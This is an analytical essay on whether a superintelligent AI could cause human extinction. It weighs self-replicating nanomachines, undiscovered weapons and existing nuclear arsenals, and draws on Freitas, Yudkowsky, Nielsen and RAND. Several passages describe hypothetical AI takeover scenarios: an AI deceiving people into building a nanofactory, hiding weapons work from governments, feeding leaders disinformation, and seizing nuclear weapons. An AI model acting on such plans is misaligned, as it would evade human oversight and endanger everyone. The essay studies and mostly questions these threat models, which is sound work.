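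Suppose one machine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and it and all its copies keep copying themselves. After n doublings, the population weighs 10⁻¹⁵ × 2ⁿ kilograms. It reaches 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the mass of carbon in all living things, when 2ⁿ equals 10³⁰, so n is 30/log₁₀2, or about 100. This takes 33 hours at 20 minutes per doubling, or 100 days at one day per doubling.

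Nearly all the damage would come at the end. The population would weigh about a kilogram after 50 doublings, and after 90 it would have used only about a thousandth of the carbon.

Some bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, but none has overrun the Earth, because they run out of food and each kind can digest only certain materials, within a limited range of temperature and acidity. Engineered machines would have limits too. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that endless doubling assumes immortal replicators, whereas real ones would probably wear out or be damaged after a finite number of copies.

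The fear that tiny machines could wipe out life, even though bacteria have not, goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book described molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous replicators could out-compete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario that became known as grey goo. The word "nanotechnology" now also covers carbon nanotubes and DNA origami, although Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that neither allows programmable manufacturing of large structures.

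### Heat, raw materials and warning time

Freitas estimated that the smallest workable grey goo replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. Its descendants could convert the whole biosphere in about two hours if nothing else limited their spread.

Distance and a shortage of raw materials would both slow self-copying machines. Machines drifting at a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, though many starting points could cut this to hours. Machines of the kind Drexler designed also need more sulphur than living things contain. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might need less.

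Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 million joules, a figure from Drexler's own work. A population of mass M that copies itself every τ seconds therefore gives off about 10⁸ × M/τ watts. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only by getting hotter:

4πR²εσT⁴ = sunlight absorbed + waste heat

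Here R is the Earth's radius, T its surface temperature in kelvins, ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, and σ a physical constant. Suppose the replicators let the Earth warm to 300 K (27 °C), which is 19 degrees above the starting point in this simple model. The planet can then radiate an extra 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. Replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds give off that much heat once their total mass reaches 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of the mass of living things.

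From then on, heat limits the total amount they can build per second. Each doubling requires twice as much building as the one before, so it takes twice as long. The first 95 or so doublings would take less than three hours, and the last 17 would take about seven months.

Freitas estimates that the replicators would need about 20 months if they kept the warming to 4 °C, which he considers close to the point of immediate detection. That seems too short, because it matches his figure for the final doubling alone. By his own rule, the whole heat-limited stage lasts about twice as long as its final doubling, so it would take more than three years. Replicators could work faster if they let the planet heat up much further. At the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days, but the heating would be obvious even without satellites.

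All these times depend on the assumed efficiency. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might release a thousand times less heat, and then the final doubling at the boiling point would take about 17 minutes. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and noted that photosynthesis, after billions of years of evolution, still uses about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon it captures.

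Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario he examined early enough for a defence, but both the monitoring and the defence would have to exist beforehand. He recommends constant infrared surveillance by satellite and a long research programme on countermeasures, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes as feasible but likely to require significant effort. Heat detection also works well only against machines that try to consume the biosphere, because machines made to kill people could stop multiplying long before they warmed the planet.

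### Yudkowsky's lower bound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described machines of that kind in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". In his scenario, an AI uses the internet to get unwitting people to make a crude nanofactory, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria" about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These would run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world on high-altitude winds and hide in people's bloodstreams. At a set time, they would kill everyone on Earth within the same second.

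Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He reasons that if a human can think of a plan this effective, a much cleverer mind could do at least as well and would probably choose something better. The story is therefore not a forecast of how people would die. It still matters whether the plan would work, because an impossible plan would not establish a lower bound.

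Freitas had already analysed a similar machine, which floats in the air, builds copies from carbon dioxide and other gases, and runs on sunlight. A cloud of such machines would grow exponentially until they began to shade one another. They would then share a fixed supply of sunlight, so the cloud would grow linearly. This "opacity brake" would take effect once they had used about 0.2% of the carbon in the air.

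The slowdown in the machines' spread would come too late to help. In the fastest case, instruments could detect a 1% dimming of sunlight after 1.85 days, and the machines would cover the sky about three and a half hours later.

Yudkowsky's machines would not need to dim the sun. On Freitas's figures, the average person's lungs would already hold about 10,000 machines by the time sunlight had fallen by 1%. Dust monitors might detect a cloud a million times smaller, when only about one person in a hundred would have one in their lungs. That would give about ten more hours of warning, but someone would first have to develop monitors that could tell the machines from ordinary dust.

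The machines would not have to spread quickly to kill everyone at the same time, because they could wait until they had reached everybody. They would have to stay unnoticed in billions of bodies in the meantime, but once in place they would work almost like a button. Inventing and building the first ones would take time and human help, so the danger depends largely on how hard that would be.

### What experiments had achieved by 2023

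titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how close anyone had come. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" turned out to be Yudkowsky's own, apparently first used in 2021. The nearest real research was on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means building diamond-like structures by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together at chosen points. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle were the main figures in a collaboration that began work on this in the early 2000s and hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030.

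One basic step would be to carry a pair of carbon atoms on the tip of a tool and leave it on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks when you can only do it by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away, which may bring the brick with it. In one of the collaboration's simulations, pulling the carbon pair back off the surface took less energy than leaving it there. A tool with germanium atoms at the tip failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time.

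In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal thought unlikely. The simulations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tip could pull hydrogen off a neighbouring tool and become useless. A factory with huge numbers of tools side by side would have to keep them apart.

The only experimental team to join the collaboration was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had only a few images of the surface, and they were too poor to show whether a carbon pair had landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and used a tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch, but did not deposit any atoms.

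titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing pace, if they were possible at all. Moriarty agreed that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Researchers had been sliding atoms across surfaces since 1990, but nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

### Experiments since 2023

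The field was more active than it looked. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a firm called Nanofactory Corporation was working on the problem in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. Its researchers, who include Freitas and Merkle, had largely stopped submitting journal papers and filed patent applications instead, as one of them explains in *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). A search of the scientific literature in 2023 would have missed most of this work.

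CBN's main advance was a new way to use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. Researchers usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they struggle to control a chemical reaction there. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of the tip and the surface. They scattered tall molecules on a silicon surface and moved a flat-ended silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a tip that maps the end of the probe, and can also react with the probe to add or remove atoms. In the first test, the team removed a chosen hydrogen atom by movement alone in 27 of 28 trials.

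In May 2026 the company reported completing the step that the earlier collaboration could not, though on silicon rather than diamond. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen site in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93% (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). They also joined a second pair to the first to make a chain of four atoms. When they built two such chains side by side, the later steps worked between 84% and 97% of the time. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

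Control was poorer on bare silicon, which lacks the hydrogen coating that kept the rest of the surface from reacting. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) deposited carbon there in only 54% of attempts, and in many of the others the tool removed a silicon atom instead. They could rarely plan more than about five steps ahead. But when they replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, the new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to remove about ten in sequence.

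In an old dispute with Drexler, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley doubted that machines could control chemical reactions by positioning the molecules. CBN has now shown that they can, at least for a few reactions. According to *Mechanosynthesis*, an article that discusses the technology's relevance to cryonics, Drexler never denied that molecular manufacturing would also need many different reactions, specialised tools, error correction and automation. Most of the work on these has yet to be done.

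The smallest replicator in Freitas's analysis has about four million times as many atoms as the X. Errors also build up. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, a run of nine steps will succeed about half the time (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52), but a run of a hundred will succeed less than once in a thousand tries. A structure that takes tens of millions of steps would need a far lower error rate or a reliable way to fix errors. Blue and colleagues have begun to repair errors by picking up stray silicon atoms.

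The conditions were also very different from those a free-living machine would face. Cowie and colleagues worked at four degrees above absolute zero, using a technique that needs an extremely good vacuum, whereas Yudkowsky's machines would have to copy themselves in ordinary air. The team also took a new image after every tiny advance of the probe, while Drexler's design for a molecular arm assumes about a million operations per second.

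titotal's description of the field is therefore out of date, but the guess of 60 years is harder to judge. CBN went from removing single hydrogen atoms to building carbon chains in about five months of published work, after many years of preparation. Nobody knows whether the remaining steps will come as quickly.

### Could an AI develop it quickly?

titotal expected AI to speed up this research only moderately over the following decade. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for large structures, so simulations rely on approximations, and researchers have to check the results by experiment. A good simulation can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. In the laboratory, people have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last attempt failed.

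A superintelligence would do better, but titotal thinks that one working in secret would face a dilemma. If it relied on people to run the experiments, it would have to work at their pace. To do without them, it would need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over more than a few years. Either way, people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping the project if they looked.

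The estimate of the near-term speed-up is dated. In 2023 AI helped titotal mainly with coding and writing bureaucratic applications. By September 2026 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had developed an AI system that can position individual molecules to build custom materials, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Systems like this remove some of the slow manual work, but they still need to be supplied with samples and a microscope.

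Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, replied that the investigation missed the main points of disagreement. He accepted that ordinary human research would probably not produce such machines within our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could build them within a few years. The failures so far are weak evidence about this, because nobody knows how much more insight, computing power and experiment the problem requires. It could take ten times as much as people have put in, or a billion times, and a million superintelligences might supply enough. Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50%, which he called a wild guess, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5%.

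Kokotajlo and titotal were both at least 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than existing microbes is physically possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive. They disagreed mainly about the laboratory. Kokotajlo thought that an automated one might take less than a year, and no more than a few years, if the superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants" to build it. He did not assume secrecy, which he conceded would probably make the work much harder. titotal objected that someone in that nation would tip off the rest of the world.

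Kokotajlo's assumption matters because an AI that commands a nation already has much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give it. The machines might help it finish a takeover, but it would have begun the takeover by other means. Kokotajlo also said that if the work took ten years or more, the AIs would probably find better ways to take over. Ben Snodin, who collects research on the risks of advanced nanotechnology, similarly thought that the technology would come relatively late even if progress greatly accelerated, though perhaps still soon in absolute terms.

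Yudkowsky broadly endorsed Kokotajlo's reply and added that he now mostly talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond atom by atom. Covalent bonds are strong links in which atoms share electrons, and all the bonds in diamond are of this kind. The new name covers many more materials, so problems specific to diamond no longer count against the idea. But proteins also have covalent backbones, so covalent bonding alone doesn't explain why the machines would be better than living cells.

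Another reader of titotal's essay, Muireall, explained that this matters because the supposed advantage of diamondoid parts is that they are stiff enough to put each atom in exactly the right place. With softer materials, molecules drift, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs a system of repair and recycling, so it would work much like a living cell.

Living cells already copy themselves. titotal notes that bacteria are larger and more fragile than the imagined machines but, unlike them, already exist, and considers DNA-based nanotechnology the most promising branch of the field. Some critics of the essay argued that an AI could skip diamond and modify living organisms instead. This makes the first step much easier, but a modified organism would be a kind of pathogen, so the claim that everyone would die in the same second would need a new argument.

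Some readers also complained that a general argument about superintelligence cannot depend on one example. *Contra EY*, a 2022 response to "AGI Ruin", observes that Yudkowsky does not find the exact method of killing very interesting. On this view, refuting one method proves little, because a superintelligence could choose another. This reply is partly fair, but Yudkowsky had for years used nanotechnology as a concrete example that was meant to be sufficient. If nanotechnology turns out to be very hard, that should at least slightly lower confidence that a fast, undetectable method exists.

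## Could a superintelligence find a weapon nobody has thought of?

If nanotechnology turned out to be a dead end, a superintelligence could look for other weapons, including ones that no human has imagined. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. Atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but a careful list of possible weapons made in 1930 would have left them out. Physicists had not yet discovered the neutron or nuclear fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits and releases energy. H. G. Wells had written about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, but nobody knew how to make one.

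When the atomic bomb was nearly ready, Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that it would never go off. "I speak as an expert in explosives", he added, as the physicist Michael Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk* (2025). But Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, which work very differently from fission bombs, so it was a poor guide to whether the bomb would work. Today's weapons may be just as poor a guide to what a superintelligence could find.

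Examples can't easily settle whether such a weapon exists. Nielsen's *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) points out that if people can describe a path to extinction in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. Publishing a convincing recipe would also create the danger it described, so anyone who knew of one would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that no such weapon exists, but it doesn't support the claim that one does, which needs a different argument.

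To conclude that an AI could find an unknown button, one needs four premises:

1. Nature allows destructive effects that nobody has discovered.
2. At least one of them could serve as a button.
3. A superintelligence could work out what it is.
4. The superintelligence could then confirm that it works, and build it, before anyone intervened.

The atomic bomb is good evidence for the first premise, but it does much less for the others.

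### Dangers hidden in nature

Nielsen's main example in *Which Future?* (2026) is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two kinds of lithium, and they believed only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel. The fallout killed an uncertain number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

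Castle Bravo shows that outstanding scientists can overlook a dangerous reaction in a device they designed. But the result was an explosion two and a half times as powerful as predicted, from a weapon that already used fusion, which is far from an unsuspected way to kill everyone. The test is also evidence against the idea that a clever enough mind could go straight from theory to a reliable weapon. The designers lacked good data on how lithium-7 behaves when very fast neutrons hit it, and an AI with the same gap in its data could have made the same mistake.

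Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, simple technologies that could end humanity. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that such technologies exist. Nielsen knows of no recipe for ruin today, but thinks a superintelligence would very likely find one.

Nielsen uses the example of ice-nine to argue that destroying the world need not take a lot of energy. Ice-nine, a form of ice imagined by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, stays solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. The crystal doesn't need much energy, because it only rearranges matter that is already there.

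A common reply is that if ice-nine were possible, a crystal would have formed by chance long ago. This makes an accident unlikely, but it rules out little that someone might design, because chance has tested almost none of the possibilities. Proteins, for example, are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of just 100 units. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each molecule had somehow been replaced by a new protein chain every trillionth of a second since the Earth formed, the total would be only about 10⁷⁶ chains.

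Evolution searches more efficiently than chance, and it favours anything that spreads. It has produced at least one global disaster. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria began to make oxygen from sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, and the oxygen probably poisoned much of the life that existed then. But this was a slow process, unlike destruction at the push of a button.

People have also recognised some hidden dangers in time. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the usual molecules, and some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. According to Nielsen, many researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. The first premise is therefore very plausible, but the second is much less certain because every known example either needed scarce materials or would take time to spread.

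### From an idea to a device

To make a new weapon, someone must work out that an effect exists, confirm it by experiment and build the device. The history of the atomic bomb shows that intelligence affects each of these steps differently.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but did not know which element could sustain one. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split it without realising. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the explanation within days. Someone who interpreted Fermi's results better could have discovered fission four years earlier.

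Confirmation took longer. A chain reaction can grow only if each fission releases more than one neutron on average. Physicists had to measure whether it does, and in 1939 they found that it does. Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. By then the United States had employed more than 100,000 people, many of them to produce less than 100 kilograms of uranium and plutonium for the first three bombs.

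Intelligence speeds up the first step most, because reading and calculation can run as fast as computers allow. It also helps with the other two by making experiments more informative and factories more efficient, but a factory still has to process the ore. Nielsen notes in *Which Future?* that at least two people outside weapons programmes have since developed plausible bomb designs, and that the bottleneck is still the nuclear material.

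The bomb project also shows that people can help build a weapon without knowing it, since most of the workers didn't know what they were making. Even so, Soviet spies learned of the project well before the first test, despite a wartime government's efforts to keep it secret. An AI would have to hide a comparable effort from the governments of the countries where it worked, unless the weapon needed far less industry.

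### How far can thought go without experiment?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he argues that no amount of thought could reveal how cells age or produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, he writes, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new". Simulations don't remove the problem, because they can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check that the missing part didn't matter. Kelly accepts that AI will greatly speed up discovery, but not that the results will be instant.

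Kelly is right about fusion reactors but overstates the case about colliders. Old experiments can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed, as Fermi's did. When a theory is good enough, builders can sometimes skip the final test. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the full design, because the mechanism was simple and physicists had already measured the quantities that mattered. They did test the more complicated plutonium design before using it.

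Nielsen's more useful rule is that experiment is a bottleneck wherever the answer depends on accidents of history. Even a perfect theory of everything and unlimited computing power would not tell anyone that human bodies use DNA, because life might have turned out differently. Thought can discover the most where accurate theories already exist and include the relevant facts. For example, researchers relied almost entirely on thought to discover public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Nielsen expects known theories to contain many more undiscovered phenomena, though he notes that nobody has yet derived even the ordinary equations of flowing water from quantum mechanics.

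Anthropic's Dario Amodei listed five things that limit the returns to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about AI's benefits:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and machines take time to build.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
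- People impose constraints through laws, institutions and habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

A hostile AI would be free to break the law, but people could still refuse to help it or try to stop it. The other four limits apply to a weapon as much as to a medicine. Amodei also thinks that, given time, AI could find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing faster experiments. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The atomic bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission. If weapons research sped up by the same factor of about ten, a similar project would take about eight months.

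*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, makes a similar point about time. It concedes that raw materials and the slowness of the physical world could be the main limits on a young superintelligence, but argues that an AI could be dangerous without unlimited intelligence or explosive growth if it were much better than people at a few of the problems that matter. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress would make an AI safe, but it doesn't show that an AI could destroy humanity at the push of a button.

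### What AI could do by late 2026

AI has already become extremely fast at theoretical work. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it within 88 hours. They proved that the equations sometimes break down under extreme conditions. But the equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, while real water consists of molecules, so the proof does not reveal a new way for water to behave.

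In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time), but it doesn't predict any new effect. Physicists had already been using the theory for decades, and experiments at the largest accelerators had confirmed its predictions, as Antipov explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (2026).

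Before releasing the proof, OpenAI had a committee of five experts check it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether it proves the theorem that OpenAI announced. The first version was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the work passed. A weapon designer would face a harder version of this problem, because the calculation would also have to match the real world, and only measurements can show whether it does.

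AI is now very good at routine research calculations. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval* (2026), each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. In several cases it seemed to be wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. A month earlier, the leading models had solved about 60% of the problems in a preliminary round, Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

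Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they apply known methods to new cases. In real research, a physicist has to build a theory, ask a good question and turn it into a calculation before there is such a problem to solve. AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. The one problem that Astra failed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the other problems. That is closer to discovering a law from data, though a single question with some wordplay in it is weak evidence.

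Open problems remain much harder. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave models 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Astra again did best, averaging 14.0%, though this figure is rough because four AI models judged the answers without reference solutions. Even so, it would be remarkable for a person to solve one in seven of these problems.

Quantum gravity probably has the most room for a new effect, since theory is least complete there. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, explains that AI can produce consistent theories in this field that nobody can test, because the necessary machines are far beyond present technology. An AI could have the right theory among a thousand others and be unable to identify it.

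### Can AI choose better experiments?

If an AI needed fewer experiments than people do, the second step would also get shorter. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this for AI research in *TasteVal* (2026). The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the coding. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end chip, and at least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

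The experiments ran one after another, so the gain saves time. If it carried over to a physical laboratory, ten years of experiments would take a little over four. The efficiency of the best models had been doubling every three months since December 2025, so a much larger gain may be close. But while better judgement can reduce the number of experiments to the few that are necessary, it cannot make a cell divide faster. The tasks also gave unusually quick and clear feedback, and scores typically took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop.

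They also tested how well models could predict the results of experiments without running them, which is a nearly direct test of Kelly's claim. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score would equal the last one and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the present trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. Thought can evidently replace some experiments, at least in a field where experiments run entirely on computers.

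None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the scientific literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may have rewarded clever combinations of known methods.

Research is harder to test when there is no score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but fell short on the research itself.

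The two findings are compatible. AI had become better than experts at improving a score by trial and error, but was still weak at open-ended questions, where success is hard to check. The search for an unknown weapon would involve many such questions. The findings show which steps are speeding up first, but they cover only the models of 2026 and can't show how far the speedup will go. A superintelligence would by definition be better than the best humans at both kinds of task.

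### What well-tested physics rules out

A superintelligence could discover only effects that exist, and physics already rules out many conceivable ones. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts of energy per particle, and nuclear reactions a few million. Colliders have explored energies of trillions of electronvolts. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that we therefore already know all the particles and forces that matter in everyday life.

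In quantum theory, if an unknown particle could push on electrons or protons, then collisions between electrons or protons could also create it, and the stronger the push, the more often they would. Colliders should therefore have produced any particle that is light enough to make and affects ordinary matter strongly. Any particle still undiscovered must be too heavy to have much effect at everyday energies, or interact so weakly that it would pass through a person with almost no effect. Sensitive balances have also ruled out any new force as strong as gravity that reaches further than about a tenth of a millimetre. Together, these results rule out a death ray based on an unknown force.

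Energy conservation sets another limit. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and no device can get more out of it. Even a perfect bomb would have to convert more than five million tonnes of matter entirely into energy to heat the oceans to boiling point. The only known practical way to convert matter completely is to combine it with antimatter. Someone would have to make the antimatter first, which would take at least as much energy as it would give back.

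Energy already stored in nature is harder to dismiss. The oceans contain so much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, that fusing all of it would release more than ten thousand times the energy needed to heat them to boiling. The deuterium doesn't ignite because it is so dilute that any reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could set off fusion in the air's nitrogen, and concluded that it would not. Nielsen is glad that their mistake was in the lithium-7 calculation and not in this one.

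We can know the laws of physics without knowing everything they allow. Nobody could have listed every virus and poison from the equations, for example. An unknown weapon that worked at everyday energies would therefore most likely be a new arrangement of familiar matter, such as an organism, a chemical or a machine. Finding one by thought alone would be difficult, because pure reasoning works best in fundamental physics, where well-tested theory leaves little room for a new weapon. Biology leaves much more room, but it is full of historical accidents that someone has to discover by experiment. This argument doesn't cover vacuum decay, which involves extreme energies, and physicists disagree about whether even arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it.

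### Two opposite errors

A superintelligence could find a push-button weapon only if such a weapon is physically possible. People who worry about AI sometimes take that for granted and conclude that a superintelligence would be bound to find one. Inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible, and a cleverer inventor would only have realised this sooner.

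Suppose there is a 50% chance that an unknown button exists, a 50% chance that a superintelligence would find it if it did, and a 20% chance that the AI could then test and build it unnoticed. The chance that all three are true is 5%. These numbers are only illustrations, but anyone who is nearly certain that a superintelligence could find and secretly build an unknown button has to be nearly certain of all three.

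Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they find a problem with each known weapon and conclude, as Leahy did, that there is nothing to fear. One discovery can make far more powerful weapons possible. Fission releases about 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. A superintelligence may also have many areas of science to search. If 50 areas each had an independent 1% chance of containing a usable weapon, the chance that at least one did would be about 39%. Nobody knows the actual number of areas or the chance for each, so the total could be far lower or far higher.

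An unknown weapon deserves some probability, but the case for AI risk should not rest on it. The probability should be higher for a weapon that takes months to develop and spread than for one that works at once, because the slower kind depends on fewer convenient facts about nature. An AI that wanted power would face much the same uncertainty. It could not plan around a weapon it had not yet discovered, whereas nuclear weapons, pathogens and factories already exist.

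## Could an AI kill everyone with weapons and industry that already exist?

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025). They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction despite these obstacles.

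The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people already regard as threats to human survival. They did not estimate a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and Vermeer doubts that such figures help anyone make policy.

Only the death of every human counted as extinction, a very strict standard. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so to leave fewer than 5,000, an attacker would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million.

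*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that predictions of extinction need separate support. Evidence that AI could cause a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster is not evidence that it could kill everyone, since people live in very different places and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why attempts to stop the disaster, survive it and recover from it would all fail.

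The RAND hypothesis is also much easier to refute than to confirm. One convincing scenario would refute it, but the team examined only three threats, so failing to find a scenario among them would not rule out the others.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The RAND team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive.

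The explosions alone would not kill everyone. On a rough calculation, if each warhead destroyed 100 square kilometres, all of them together would destroy about 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1% of the Earth's land. They could still kill billions, because roughly half of all people live on about 1% of the land.

Many more people could die in the nuclear winter that followed, when smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. According to Vermeer, bombing the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland with radiation. But a cloud much smaller than the asteroid's could still cause years of famine. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out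 humans if they had happened today.

An AI would also struggle to launch all 12,000 warheads, because only about a third are on missiles or at bomber bases. Many of the others are in storage or waiting to be dismantled.

The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive leaders with disinformation or false technical data, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. In its report, the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

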